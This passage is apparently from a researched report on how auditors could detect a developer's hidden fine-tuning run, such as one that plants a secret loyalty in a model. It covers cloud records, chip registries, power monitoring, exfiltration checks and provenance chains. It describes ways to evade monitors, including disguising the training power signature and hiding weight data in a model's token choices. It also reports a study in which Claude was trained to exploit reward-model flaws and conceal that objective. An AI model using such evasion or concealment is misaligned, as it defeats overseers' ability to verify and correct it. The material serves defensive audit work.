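The list could also include the developer's employees, to cover an engineer who pays with a personal card. The more employees it includes, the more private activity the search exposes. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 40 can copy the weights out or put a checkpoint into a release, and 4% of all staff rent AI chips privately. Searching for all 5,000 would turn up about 200 people with private projects, which might include a second business, a job application or research into their own illness. Searching for only the 40 would turn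 up one or two. If the guilty employee is among the 40, the smaller search finds the same account as the larger one, though neither finds an account rented in a relative's name.

The law limits such searches to different degrees. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops cloud companies from handing over a customer's stored files without consent or legal process. It lets them give basic account records to private parties, but the companies' own privacy terms may be stricter. In the European Union, a cloud company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data, and data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's request.

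Searching only the 40 is easier to defend, especially if they agree to it when they take the role. The cloud company could report only rentals of AI chips during the audit period, and send them to the auditor without telling the employer. It could also leave out very small rentals, but the cut-off would have to be well below 80 chip-hours.

A less intrusive option is to ask about someone only after the developer's logs show that they copied the weights without a good reason. Nearly everyone would avoid scrutiny, but this approach depends on the logs being complete and trustworthy.

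### Customer-identity rules

Surveys would work better if cloud companies had to establish who their customers are. In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule. As Heim and colleagues describe it, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own or control them, and report those customers' large training runs to the department.

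The proposal partly implemented President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A January 2021 order also called for identity checks on foreign customers, so part of the basis for the rule remained. The department does not appear to have issued a final version by late 2026.

Even a final rule would leave a large gap for this kind of audit, because it would not require checks on American customers. An engineer in California could still open an account as before, although a foreign state that rented chips through a shell company might have to reveal its ownership. Heim and colleagues suggest extending the checks to domestic customers who use compute at frontier-training scale. The executive order's threshold for reporting a training run was 10²⁶ operations, about a million times what H100s would typically perform in 80 chip-hours.

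The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to remote use of controlled chips, letting the government require a licence when foreign customers rent them over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. It too is aimed at foreign users. It could give cloud companies a stronger reason to find out who is behind a foreign account, but it would not give auditors access to that information.

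### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each sale and transfer of advanced AI chips. Heim and colleagues propose one so that governments can check that cloud companies have declared all their clusters. An auditor with access could compare the registry's entries for the developer and its affiliates with the hardware register, which would reveal chips that a subsidiary bought from its own budget.

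The 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their peak of 989 trillion each. To help an auditor find two hidden servers, a registry would need a much lower threshold and would have to record individual chips, including second-hand ones. It would still show only who owned the chips, not who rented them for an afternoon. If a false buyer fooled the seller, as prosecutors allege happened in the server-diversion case, the registry would list the false name too.

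Location checks address the risk that a chip may not stay where the seller sent it. The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, would require these checks for exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), possible methods include inspections, company statements, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online.

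Companies can check such a signal by measuring its delay. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within a two-millisecond round trip is at most about 200 kilometres away. This rules out most other countries but cannot distinguish between neighbouring buildings.

Accounts differ on whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. An auditor could ask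 a developer that uses Fleet Intelligence for the full list of its chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips. In November, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The export-control measures in the defence bill were not yet law in early December, when Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass them (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

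Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so people would have time to move hardware before the inspectors arrive. Similarly, a developer that knows the date of a process audit visit can clear out a rack. For auditors of American developers, though, the bill's main limitation is that it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so a server in a Nevada data centre would not need a location check.

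### Counting chips by their identities

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret cryptographic key from the factory that works as a device identity. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the manufacturer's certificates can verify that the signature came from that chip. An auditor could use this to count the chips in a cluster:

1. The auditor sends a new random number to every chip.
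2. Each chip signs the number with its key and returns the result.
3. The auditor verifies the signatures and counts the different identities.
4. The auditor compares the identities with the developer's register and the sellers' delivery records.

A non-working replica can't produce a valid signature, and the developer can't count the same chip twice. The developer also can't replay an old answer, because the random number is new. But a chip somewhere else could answer over the network as if it were in the rack, so the auditor would also need to check locations or disconnect the cluster from outside networks during the count.

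Like other tests of a declared cluster, the count alone misses chips that nobody connects, because they can't respond. Comparing the count with delivery records can reveal these omissions. Suppose sellers delivered 1,540 chips for the invented developer's Clusters A and B, and 1,500 respond. Repair records show that 24 of the other 40 went back to the manufacturer. The remaining 16 would fill two servers, and the auditor can now ask about them by serial number and delivery date.

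This method works best for chips the developer bought in its own name. It can count the chips in a rented cluster if the cloud company cooperates, but it can't find a cloud account the auditor doesn't know about. Older chips may lack a suitable identity, and a manufacturer would have to agree to share its records.

### Comparing different companies' filings

Public companies report on their own customers, suppliers and loans, so their filings may describe a developer's compute without the developer's involvement. An auditor can find some information there that it would otherwise have to request. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic. Anthropic was still private and had filed none of them. Most concerned investment funds that held its shares,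 but a few described compute in detail. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028.

An auditor would start with these outside filings and look for each arrangement in the developer's inventory. The TeraWulf filing gives a landlord, a site and a delivery date. If the inventory for 2028 had no entry for that site, the auditor could write to the landlord.

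An auditor who relied on filings alone would miss some very large deals. In an April 2026 press release, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced a multi-year agreement to supply Anthropic with compute, reportedly worth about $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors searched the text of CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings that July and found no mention of Anthropic, though the filings may cover the deal without naming the customer.

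CoreWeave had announced the deal publicly, so this doesn't mean that anyone was hiding it. Companies decide what to include in filings based on what matters to their investors, and they can often leave a customer unnamed or include a contract in a larger total. Broadcom named Anthropic in its announcement of a chip-financing deal but called it "a customer" in the related filing. The auditor should therefore search press releases too, and compare amounts and dates where a name is missing.

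Regulators can ask a company about a gap in its filings. When SpaceX's draft prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic for compute, SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contract itself. An auditor without that authority would have to ask the developer for the contract and the supplier for confirmation.

Filings are most useful for finding large clusters and the suppliers behind them. They are published months after the events they describe, many suppliers are private companies that publish very little, and a $240 cloud bill is too small to be listed separately in anyone's accounts. But once the auditor has found a supplier through a filing, they can use a blank-form request to ask about accounts of any size.

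## Can a hidden cluster be found by its power use or other physical traces?

A cluster left out of a developer's filings still uses electricity, gives off heat and takes up space in a building. Utilities, landlords and satellite companies hold records of these traces. Most research on using such evidence concerns AI treaties, under which inspectors would look for large undeclared training runs.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a cluster needs more cooling as it uses more power. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts. Parshall counts about 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip, including the rest of the server, and adds 60% for cooling. Sixteen chips, or two servers, then draw about 26 kW at the electricity meter, as much as 20 American households. Because the cooling figure is uncertain, the true total could be from about 21 to 34 kW. Newer chips do the same work with less power.

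### Buildings and satellite images

In satellite images, cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates how this sign weakens as sites get smaller. It uses a round figure of 1 kW per chip, which is lower than Parshall's total including cooling.

| H100 chips | Power | What shows from outside |
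|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on something the size of a 12-metre container |

The best evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from an image classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think someone deliberately concealing a site could hide 10,000 chips or more.

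The research group Epoch AI looks for large data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips, about 78%, to the companies that owned them. The 15% figure comes from a search for large sites only.

Images can help an auditor check a site that a developer or supplier has already named. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using them to work out when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. An auditor could use the same method to check whether TeraWulf's 401 MW site in Kentucky opened when the company said in its filing that it would.

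But images don't show what a data centre computes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images may show that a site is in use, because constant work and cooling keep its temperature steady. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not establish who uses it.

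### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall studied whether someone could hide a large training run from satellites by splitting it among many small sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would not require clusters below that size to be registered. The invented developer's hidden run also used 16 chips, but for five hours, whereas Parshall's sites run day and night for up to two years.

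A site like that would stand out in a home, but Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, so power use alone leaves too many candidates. The next test is steadiness, measured by load factor, which is a building's average power divided by its peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, while a cluster that runs nonstop has one close to 1.

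Few buildings draw power that steadily. Among buildings averaging at least 50 kW, Parshall counted those with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Six qualified in a sample of 796 metered buildings, mostly universities and public buildings, and about eight out of 492,000 did in a national simulation. If the metered sample were typical, the national figure would be about 3,700. Inspectors could visit that many buildings, but the estimate leaves out those averaging between 25 and 50 kW.

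Utilities already search for unusual loads, some of them smaller than 26 kW. Parshall collected cases from several countries:

- Sacramento's utility sent police lists of customers with high consumption, to help them find cannabis growers. By 2023 the threshold was 2,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, or an average of 3.8 kW, according to filings in a lawsuit over the practice.
- In Chelan County, Washington, the utility had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines and other heavy users by March 2018, and 19 of them had shut down.
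- In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 million kWh a year. Parshall estimates that the lighting at each site drew 20 to 32 kW. BC Hydro, the utility, says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%.

BC Hydro's methods included an energy balance, which subtracts the electricity recorded by customers' meters from the electricity entering the line that supplies them. After normal losses, the difference is electricity that nobody is paying for, so this method can't expose a cluster whose owner pays the bill. Almost all of Parshall's cases involved theft or businesses on household tariffs, which gave the utilities their own reasons to look. They would have no such reason to investigate a paying commercial customer unless a regulator asked them to.

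### Clusters behind a larger user's meter

A cluster can also share a meter with a factory or office block. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice it if the host used at least five times as much power, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips in this way. The electricity data can't identify the right one, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of *S* hidden clusters, they would need this many visits:

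235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/*S*))

Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 such clusters. The formula then gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over two years. That looks feasible, since America's workplace-safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. For a single hidden cluster, though, the formula gives about 223,000 visits, which would take OSHA more than seven years. A large run is easier to catch because it uses many sites and inspectors need to find only one of them, whereas a fine-tuning run needs only one site.

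These figures also assume that every visit to the right building succeeds. If half of those visits failed, inspectors would need twice as many visits to catch the larger run, and more than four times as many to catch a single cluster. Parshall assumes the meter readings are reliable, leaves out sites that generate power off the grid, and does not address the law on who may see customers' data. The search also excludes declared data centres, because the treaty would have inspectors check them separately.

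A five-hour run is much harder to detect than a cluster that runs for two years. At 26 kW, it would use 130 kWh, which an average American household uses in about four and a half days. If it shared a meter with a host averaging 128 kW, it would add about 0.14% to the monthly bill. Even on its own meter, a run that short wouldn't produce the steady load that Parshall's test relies on.

Parshall tried to detect short jobs by the jump in power when they start. The test added the load of a 16-chip cluster to real recordings from the Caltech campus, for one or six hours at a time. At one building's main meter, the method detected the start in at least 98% of cases, with no more than about three false alarms a week. On the total load of the much larger line supplying the campus, it did no better than chance. The meters took a reading every second, whereas utilities usually keep readings for every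 15 minutes or every hour. False alarms would also overwhelm a national search. One a day on each of America's roughly 200,000 local distribution lines would add up to six million a month.

### Telling training from other work

Other researchers have tried to recognise training inside a data centre that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a regular cycle in the power use of large training runs. About once a second, the chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Serving users doesn't produce this regular cycle. The cycle's timing drifts as machines slow down or warm up, so the paper adapts a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow it.

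In tests on simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of power readings when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of innocent cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

They then simulated an operator who knew the method and tried to disguise the rhythm. Most of the disguises barely worked. The most effective one hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but when the researchers combined the evidence from a whole day, they still caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a test on a small language model, this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. An increase that large would be very expensive for a frontier training run. For the invented fine-tuning run, it would raise the cost from $240 to about $463.

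A bigger difficulty for an audit is that a run that instils a secret loyalty would be part of what the simulation treats as normal background activity. The simulated data centre always has four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background, which together account for a tenth of peak power. The method looks for one dominant run on top of these.

Total energy use is a weaker guide to how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured how much energy an Nvidia A100 chip uses per operation. The answer varied about 25-fold, mainly with the precision of the numbers it was multiplying. An operator could therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else. In the worst case, the energy total could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole capacity. (The figure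 can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.)

With every additional check the researchers considered, including repeating the declared work to measure its energy use, the figure fell to 0.059. If that held for the invented developer's Cluster A, about 42,500 chip-hours a month could still be hidden work, enough for about 530 runs of 80 chip-hours each.

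### When the reference recordings are wrong

Measuring closer to the chip gives better results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. Kimpson fitted a detection model only to current from permitted work, which meant serving users and sitting idle, and the model flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

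These results depended on a complete set of reference recordings. Kimpson used some recordings to teach the model what was normal and others to set the alarm threshold. When both sets left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would quickly have noticed the mistake. When only the teaching set left it out, the threshold rose until idle time no longer caused an alarm. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Including some training in the reference recordings could have the same effect.

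An inspector can test for a silent failure by running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But Kimpson found that this test can miss some cases in which the reference recordings contain training.

An auditor would have trouble building a complete reference for an AI developer, because a research cluster runs many kinds of jobs and new ones appear every week. Training and fine-tuning are also permitted there, so a secret run may draw the same current as an authorised one. The method would be more useful on a cluster that the developer says it uses only to serve customers, where any training would need an explanation.

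### Physical evidence in the audit of one developer

An auditor reconstructing a model's history usually arrives after the training run is over, so it can't install meters beforehand as treaty inspectors can. Satellite archives, utility bills and perhaps a data centre's own power logs will still exist, but readings taken several times a second probably won't unless someone arranged to keep them. A private auditor also has no general right to search a utility's records of other customers. With the developer's consent, it can get records for the developer's own addresses, but it already knows about those.

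These limits matter less inside a declared data centre, where the auditor can subtract the readings for every registered rack from the power supplied to a hall. Two unregistered servers working at full load would leave about 16 kW unexplained, before cooling. In Cluster A, where 1,000 chips draw about 1 MW, that is 1.6% of the load and might show up in hourly logs. If the servers ran for only five hours, however, their use would be about 0.01% of the monthly total. The auditor should therefore also walk through the building, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking that it has no hidden rooms.

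The table shows how far physical evidence can go for each hiding place.

| Hiding place | Can physical evidence rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A separate site with 10,000 chips or more | Mostly, unless somebody has gone to great lengths to conceal it |
| A smaller site that runs for months on its own meter | Often, if a regulator has utilities search their records |
| A small cluster behind a larger user's meter | Only with a very large number of inspections |
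| Unregistered servers in a declared data centre | Partly, through rack-level power readings and a walk-through |
| A known site of a subsidiary or partner lab | No, though it can confirm the site's size and opening date |
| Rented cloud machines, a personal account or a fine-tuning service | No |

Rented machines are the hardest case to detect because a run on them doesn't need a new building, new chips or a new power connection. In a 10 MW data centre, 16 chips account for about 0.26% of the load, and the same chips might draw just as much power for a different customer.

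## Can auditors follow the model's weights instead of finding every machine?

Anyone who wants to alter a developer's model on rented chips has to give those chips a copy of it. An auditor who can't find every machine might therefore keep track of the weights. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Exit: fine-tuning the model on an undeclared machine takes a copy of the weights, which has to come from somewhere the developer keeps them.
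- Return: the altered weights can affect users only after somebody puts them into a system that serves users.
- Records: the developer logs both movements in a form that whoever ordered the run can't alter.
- Checking: someone compares the logs with the copies and releases that the developer authorised.

If all four hold, the auditor could discover the invented developer's hidden run without knowing about the second cloud account. The security team's log would show a checkpoint leaving Cluster A, and the altered file would fail a check before release.

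Auditors can expose a hidden run by catching either the weights leaving the developer's systems or the resulting model coming back. The return is easier to watch because a large model may have dozens of copies, any of which could leak over several years, but only a few routes into release. Someone who used a copy stolen long before the audit, or who trained a different model, would still have to get the result into the developer's product.

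Developers may not reliably watch even that route. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, sorts developers' defences into three levels. Under Plan A, a developer prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Plan B lacks the data record, and Plan C also lacks the protection against swaps. The note's author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, where a swap is probably the easiest way to produce a secretly loyal model.

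### Watching copies leave

A developer can restrict which staff and programs may read the weights, and log each read with the reader's identity, the file, the time, the amount of data and the destination. The auditor then checks that every full copy had an authorised purpose, such as a backup or a delivery to a partner. The log also has to cover copies made within a site, because weights sent to an unregistered server in the next rack never cross the building's outside connection.

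Developers can also limit how much data leaves a site. If a site could send at most 10 gigabytes a day to unapproved destinations, sending out a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025 and called them preliminary.

Servers that answer users need an exception, since they send out text all day, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in its choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this. A language model picks each token by a random draw from the likely candidates. A trusted second server that knows the random seed, the number that fixes the draws, can repeat them and look for tokens that differ. Even without tampering, a few will differ because chips round numbers slightly differently. On one open model with 30 billion parameters,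 the check cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the maximum. In the paper's example, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) describe a monitor that adds up weak evidence of a leak over many responses in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. It typically raised the alarm within 6 to 14 responses when the attacker didn't know the seed, but it missed some slower leaks by better-informed attackers across 250 responses. They point out that no such check can close the channel, because a server has to reply. Slow leaks are less of a problem for this audit than for protecting short secrets, because fine-tuning a large model requires a full copy of it.

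### Hashing a data centre's traffic

An access log depends on software that the developer controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that does not depend on that software. The design, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, is meant for agreements between rival states.

The design uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Identical files always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with that hash or work back from the hash to the file. The process has five steps:

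1. A device on every connection between the data centre and the outside world reads the traffic in both directions.
2. It hashes the traffic in batches and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector and the operator both record the time.
3. The operator keeps the data itself.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that doesn't show it to the inspector.
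5. The facility checks that the data gives the same hash, then reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same data.

The operator can't invent a harmless explanation afterwards, because invented data would give the wrong hash. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The device also overwrites spare fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to hide messages in the fields or the timing.

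Storage looks affordable. For a site with 100,000 chips serving users at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator's records would take up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The size of the weights helps the auditor. Suppose each hash covers 100 full-sized packets, or about 150 kilobytes. Sending out a two-terabyte model would then create about 13.3 million hashes. If the inspector challenged one hash in a million, the chance of missing the whole transfer would be:

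0.999999^13,300,000 ≈ 0.000002

Even a tiny random sample of hashes would therefore almost certainly include part of the transfer. If traffic per chip were the same as in the storage estimate, the invented developer, with 1,600 chips, would face about 370 challenges a day. If a challenge landed on the transfer, the developer would have to produce a slice of the weights and explain where it was going.

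Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device in software, though they expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design needs guards to stop anyone adding a cable or carrying a disk out, and the device can't cover traffic sent before it was installed. The largest remaining gap is information hidden in the model's answers. At a site with 200,000 chips, they estimate that an operator who controlled every answer could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, even with replay checks. The estimate builds on Rinberg and colleagues' result of under 0.5%, but assumes far more traffic.

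The design deliberately leaves out undeclared machines, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate subgoal. An auditor who follows the weights can accept this omission more easily than a treaty inspector can. If every copy of the model is at a monitored site, a copy has to leave before an undeclared machine elsewhere can fine-tune the model.

### Tracing a released model backwards

To follow the weights, the auditor starts with the model that users receive and traces its history. A provenance record for a checkpoint contains the checkpoint's hash, the hash of its parent (the checkpoint that training started from), and references to the run, code and data that produced it. The people responsible sign the record. If each record also includes the previous record's hash, changing an old record breaks every link after it.

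Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have developers store the weights, data and settings at every training step, but they expect major storage problems. Saving a two-terabyte model after each of 10,000 updates would take 20 petabytes for the weights alone. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that existing provenance systems assume someone can fully specify a task before it runs, which isn't true of training a neural network. It proposes recording a hash-like commitment to the checkpoint after each pass through the data.

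*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a working chain of records from training to deployment. Each run writes a file listing its parent, each set of deployable weights lists the run that made it, and each deployment lists its weights. The software marks the link between two training stages as "linked" or "missing", but it does this by comparing file paths, so it could mark a different file saved in the same place as "linked".

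Comparing hashes would catch that, and it also catches honest mistakes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) hashed public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, a model widely used to study training, and found that some files with different labels contained exactly the same weights. Checking the files' size, or whether they loaded, would have missed the problem.

The last link connects the approved checkpoint to the servers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised one. The developer would then regularly compare the hash of the model in use with the approved hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

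Outsiders can test a served model too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama, an open model, deviated from the reference weights. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), 250 requests were enough to distinguish honest services from complete substitutes in tests covering 240 pairs of models. A loyal copy is harder to detect because it may differ only slightly from the original. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that a fingerprint test can accept a derivative of the claimed model, because the derivative looks closer to that model than to any other. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that substitution is hardest to detect when the substitute answers only a small share of requests.

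*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to verify a small fraction of a service's answers, which reduced throughput by less than 1%. It is designed to catch providers who substitute cheaper models, but the sample could miss a swap that affected only a few chosen users.

### Proving what went into a training run

A complete chain of hashes can still contain a false list of training data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) warned that a developer might construct a second, false training history that ends in exactly the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded with "proof-of-training-data", meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor which data produced a model. Under their version, the developer hands over the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints.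 The auditor then has three main tests:

- Retraining: the auditor repeats a few segments of the training and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.
- Memorisation: a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. The auditor measures this as the average error on text held back from training, minus the error on the training text. It should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that text.
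- Data order: the developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one example would change the whole order, so a false dataset won't fit the checkpoints.

Apart from retraining, these tests added as little as 1.3% to the cost of training. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, a small language model, and on some of the Pythia models. The memorisation test can't find secretly added data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Retraining did detect added text of a different kind when it equalled 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens. That is about 25 million tokens, more than twice as many as the ten-million-token run that could instil a loyalty. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns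 from scores on its own answers, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will train on.

Later work has followed two lines. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which show that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing its contents, but these are still slow for full training runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies how a particular checkpoint performs on chosen text instead of proving every step, but a loyal model could also perform well on that text.

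*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster method that doesn't produce that kind of proof for every step. At every update, the software adds a signed entry to a permanent record, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It also repeats randomly chosen updates. On models of up to two billion parameters, repeating 1% of the updates slowed training by at most 19% in the main tests. The method reliably detected added data that Choi and colleagues' statistical tests could not. But it assumes that the developer can't forge the signing program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

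If someone trained the model elsewhere between two recorded updates, the weights' fingerprints would no longer match. Undeclared data inside a recorded update is harder to catch because the auditor has to repeat that update. Ten million undeclared tokens in batches of 500,000 would affect only 20 updates, and repeating a random 1% of all updates would catch at least one of them about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). For a short fine-tuning stage, the auditor should therefore repeat every update, which would take only about as much compute as the stage itself.

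### Testing the premises

Some copies of the weights are already outside the developer's systems, held with its permission by partner labs, cloud hosts or customers. If one of them used its copy for a secret run, no new transfer out of the developer's systems would be needed. The developer therefore needs a register of these copies that records who can read each one and whether it can return to the developer. If a partner returns a checkpoint without training records, the auditor should treat that as a gap in the record of the weights' history.

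The altered part may also be small. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, an add-on file of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes. The main file's hash stays the same even though the model behaves differently. If an adapter were a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model, it would create only about 13,300 traffic hashes on the way in. Challenging one hash in a million would catch it about 1.3% of the time, and the inspector would have to challenge about one in 4,450 to catch it 95% of the time. It is more practical to require approval for everything the server loads, including adapters, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, and the rules that decide which model answers which user.

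Training data prepared on an outside machine is a more serious exception, because the official run then alters the model and still has a valid provenance record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims" about the data. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers log every change to a dataset, require several people to approve it, and record which model wrote each synthetic example. An auditor can use those records to see what changed and whom to ask about it.

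Executives are the main threat to the records, since one might order an unlogged copy or have someone rewrite the log. Besides using write-once storage, the developer can send a hash of each record to an outside body when staff create it, so that an auditor can detect later changes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests a similar rule for international agreements, under which developers would commit all checkpoints and their training data to at least one independent body without revealing them. The hashes don't show whether an entry was true when staff made it. Requiring three signatures for a release also adds little if an executive can appoint all the signers.

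### What training data revealed in a blind test

Good records of the inputs are useful only if auditors can find something in them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested this by giving a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 such flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. They trained Claude on synthetic documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it began exploiting the other five as well. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

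Three teams received the weights and a large sample of the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts to the model. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main data file were synthetic documents.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
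| 4 | Prompts only | More than 70 | No |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, tools that link a model's internal activity to recognisable concepts and to training texts that involve them. Team 3 got the model to mention reward models and then searched the data. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using the fastest team's prompt, would have returned the same documents.

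None of the successful teams needed to know which machines had trained the model. But the people running the test gave them the incriminating documents, and someone hiding a loyalty would try to withhold the equivalent file. The documents also described the flaws outright, so this was an easier case than a loyalty taught through example conversations. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams that differed in size and background. Still, Lamerton and Roger's monitor also found some loyalty examples when it had the training data. Both experiments give auditors a reason to insist on proof that the data they receive is complete.

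### A chain with one broken link

Suppose the invented developer's released model went through four stages. The auditor starts with the copy on the servers and works backwards, checking that the file used at each stage has the same hash as the recorded parent.

| Checkpoint | How the developer made it | Recorded parent | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served copy | Deployment, with two approvals | Release | Yes |
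| Release | Compression to save memory | Reasoner | Yes |
| Reasoner | Reinforcement learning on Cluster B | Chat | No |
| Chat | Fine-tuning on Cluster A | Base | Yes |
| Base | Main training run on Cluster A | None | Not applicable |

The run that made Reasoner loaded a file from the folder where Chat belonged, but the file's hash didn't match Chat's. Software that compared only file paths would have accepted it. The later records are all accurate, and they trace the released model back to the wrong file.

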